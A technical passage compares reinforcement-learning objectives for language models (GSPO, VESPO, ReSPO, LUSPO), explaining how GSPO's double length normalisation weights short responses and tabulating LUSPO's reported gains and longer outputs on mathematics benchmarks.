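VESPO's 10.9-point lead over GSPO on the larger model with 8 updates disappears here, though VESPO is well ahead on the smaller model. The two teams used different settings. Chen and colleagues limited the larger model's responses to 8,192 tokens instead of 16,384, penalised long ones and evaluated the final checkpoint. ReSPO's developers measured its lead over VESPO with 32 updates at 1 to 2 points, about the size of the standard errors.

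### Length in the gradient

GSPO divides by length twice. The root averages the log-ratios, and differentiating it brings out another factor of 1/|y|, so each token's gradient has the multiplier

W^(1/|y|) × A / |y|

With equal advantages, each token in a correct 100-token response is reinforced about ten times as strongly as each token in a correct 1,000-token response. Long wrong responses also get a weaker penalty per token than short ones. GRPO has the same 1/length factor, but Liu and colleagues argue that it does more harm in GSPO, where clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones, so the push towards short correct responses dominates.

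LUSPO keeps the root and multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the extra factor. The standard policy gradient likewise sums the terms for a response's tokens without dividing by its length.

| Model and tests | GSPO | LUSPO | Average tokens, GSPO | Average tokens, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, four mathematics benchmarks | 37.3% | 41.3% | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B, two mathematics competitions | 68.0% | 80.0% | 6,757 | 11,014 |

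On six benchmarks that combine images and text, LUSPO averaged 45.6 per cent and GSPO 43.6. The developers reported all these results themselves. LUSPO's responses were 50 to 60 per cent longer in the two mathematics settings, so the gains may come largely from letting the model reason at greater length.

It isn't clear that GSPO generally shortens responses. Liu and colleagues saw lengths collapse when they trained a vision-language model on one dataset, but lengths grew under GSPO when they added harder mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues found similar growth in length under GRPO, GSPO and CTPO. In one of Shen and colleagues' runs, responses under GSPO grew beyond 3,000 tokens shortly before training collapsed.
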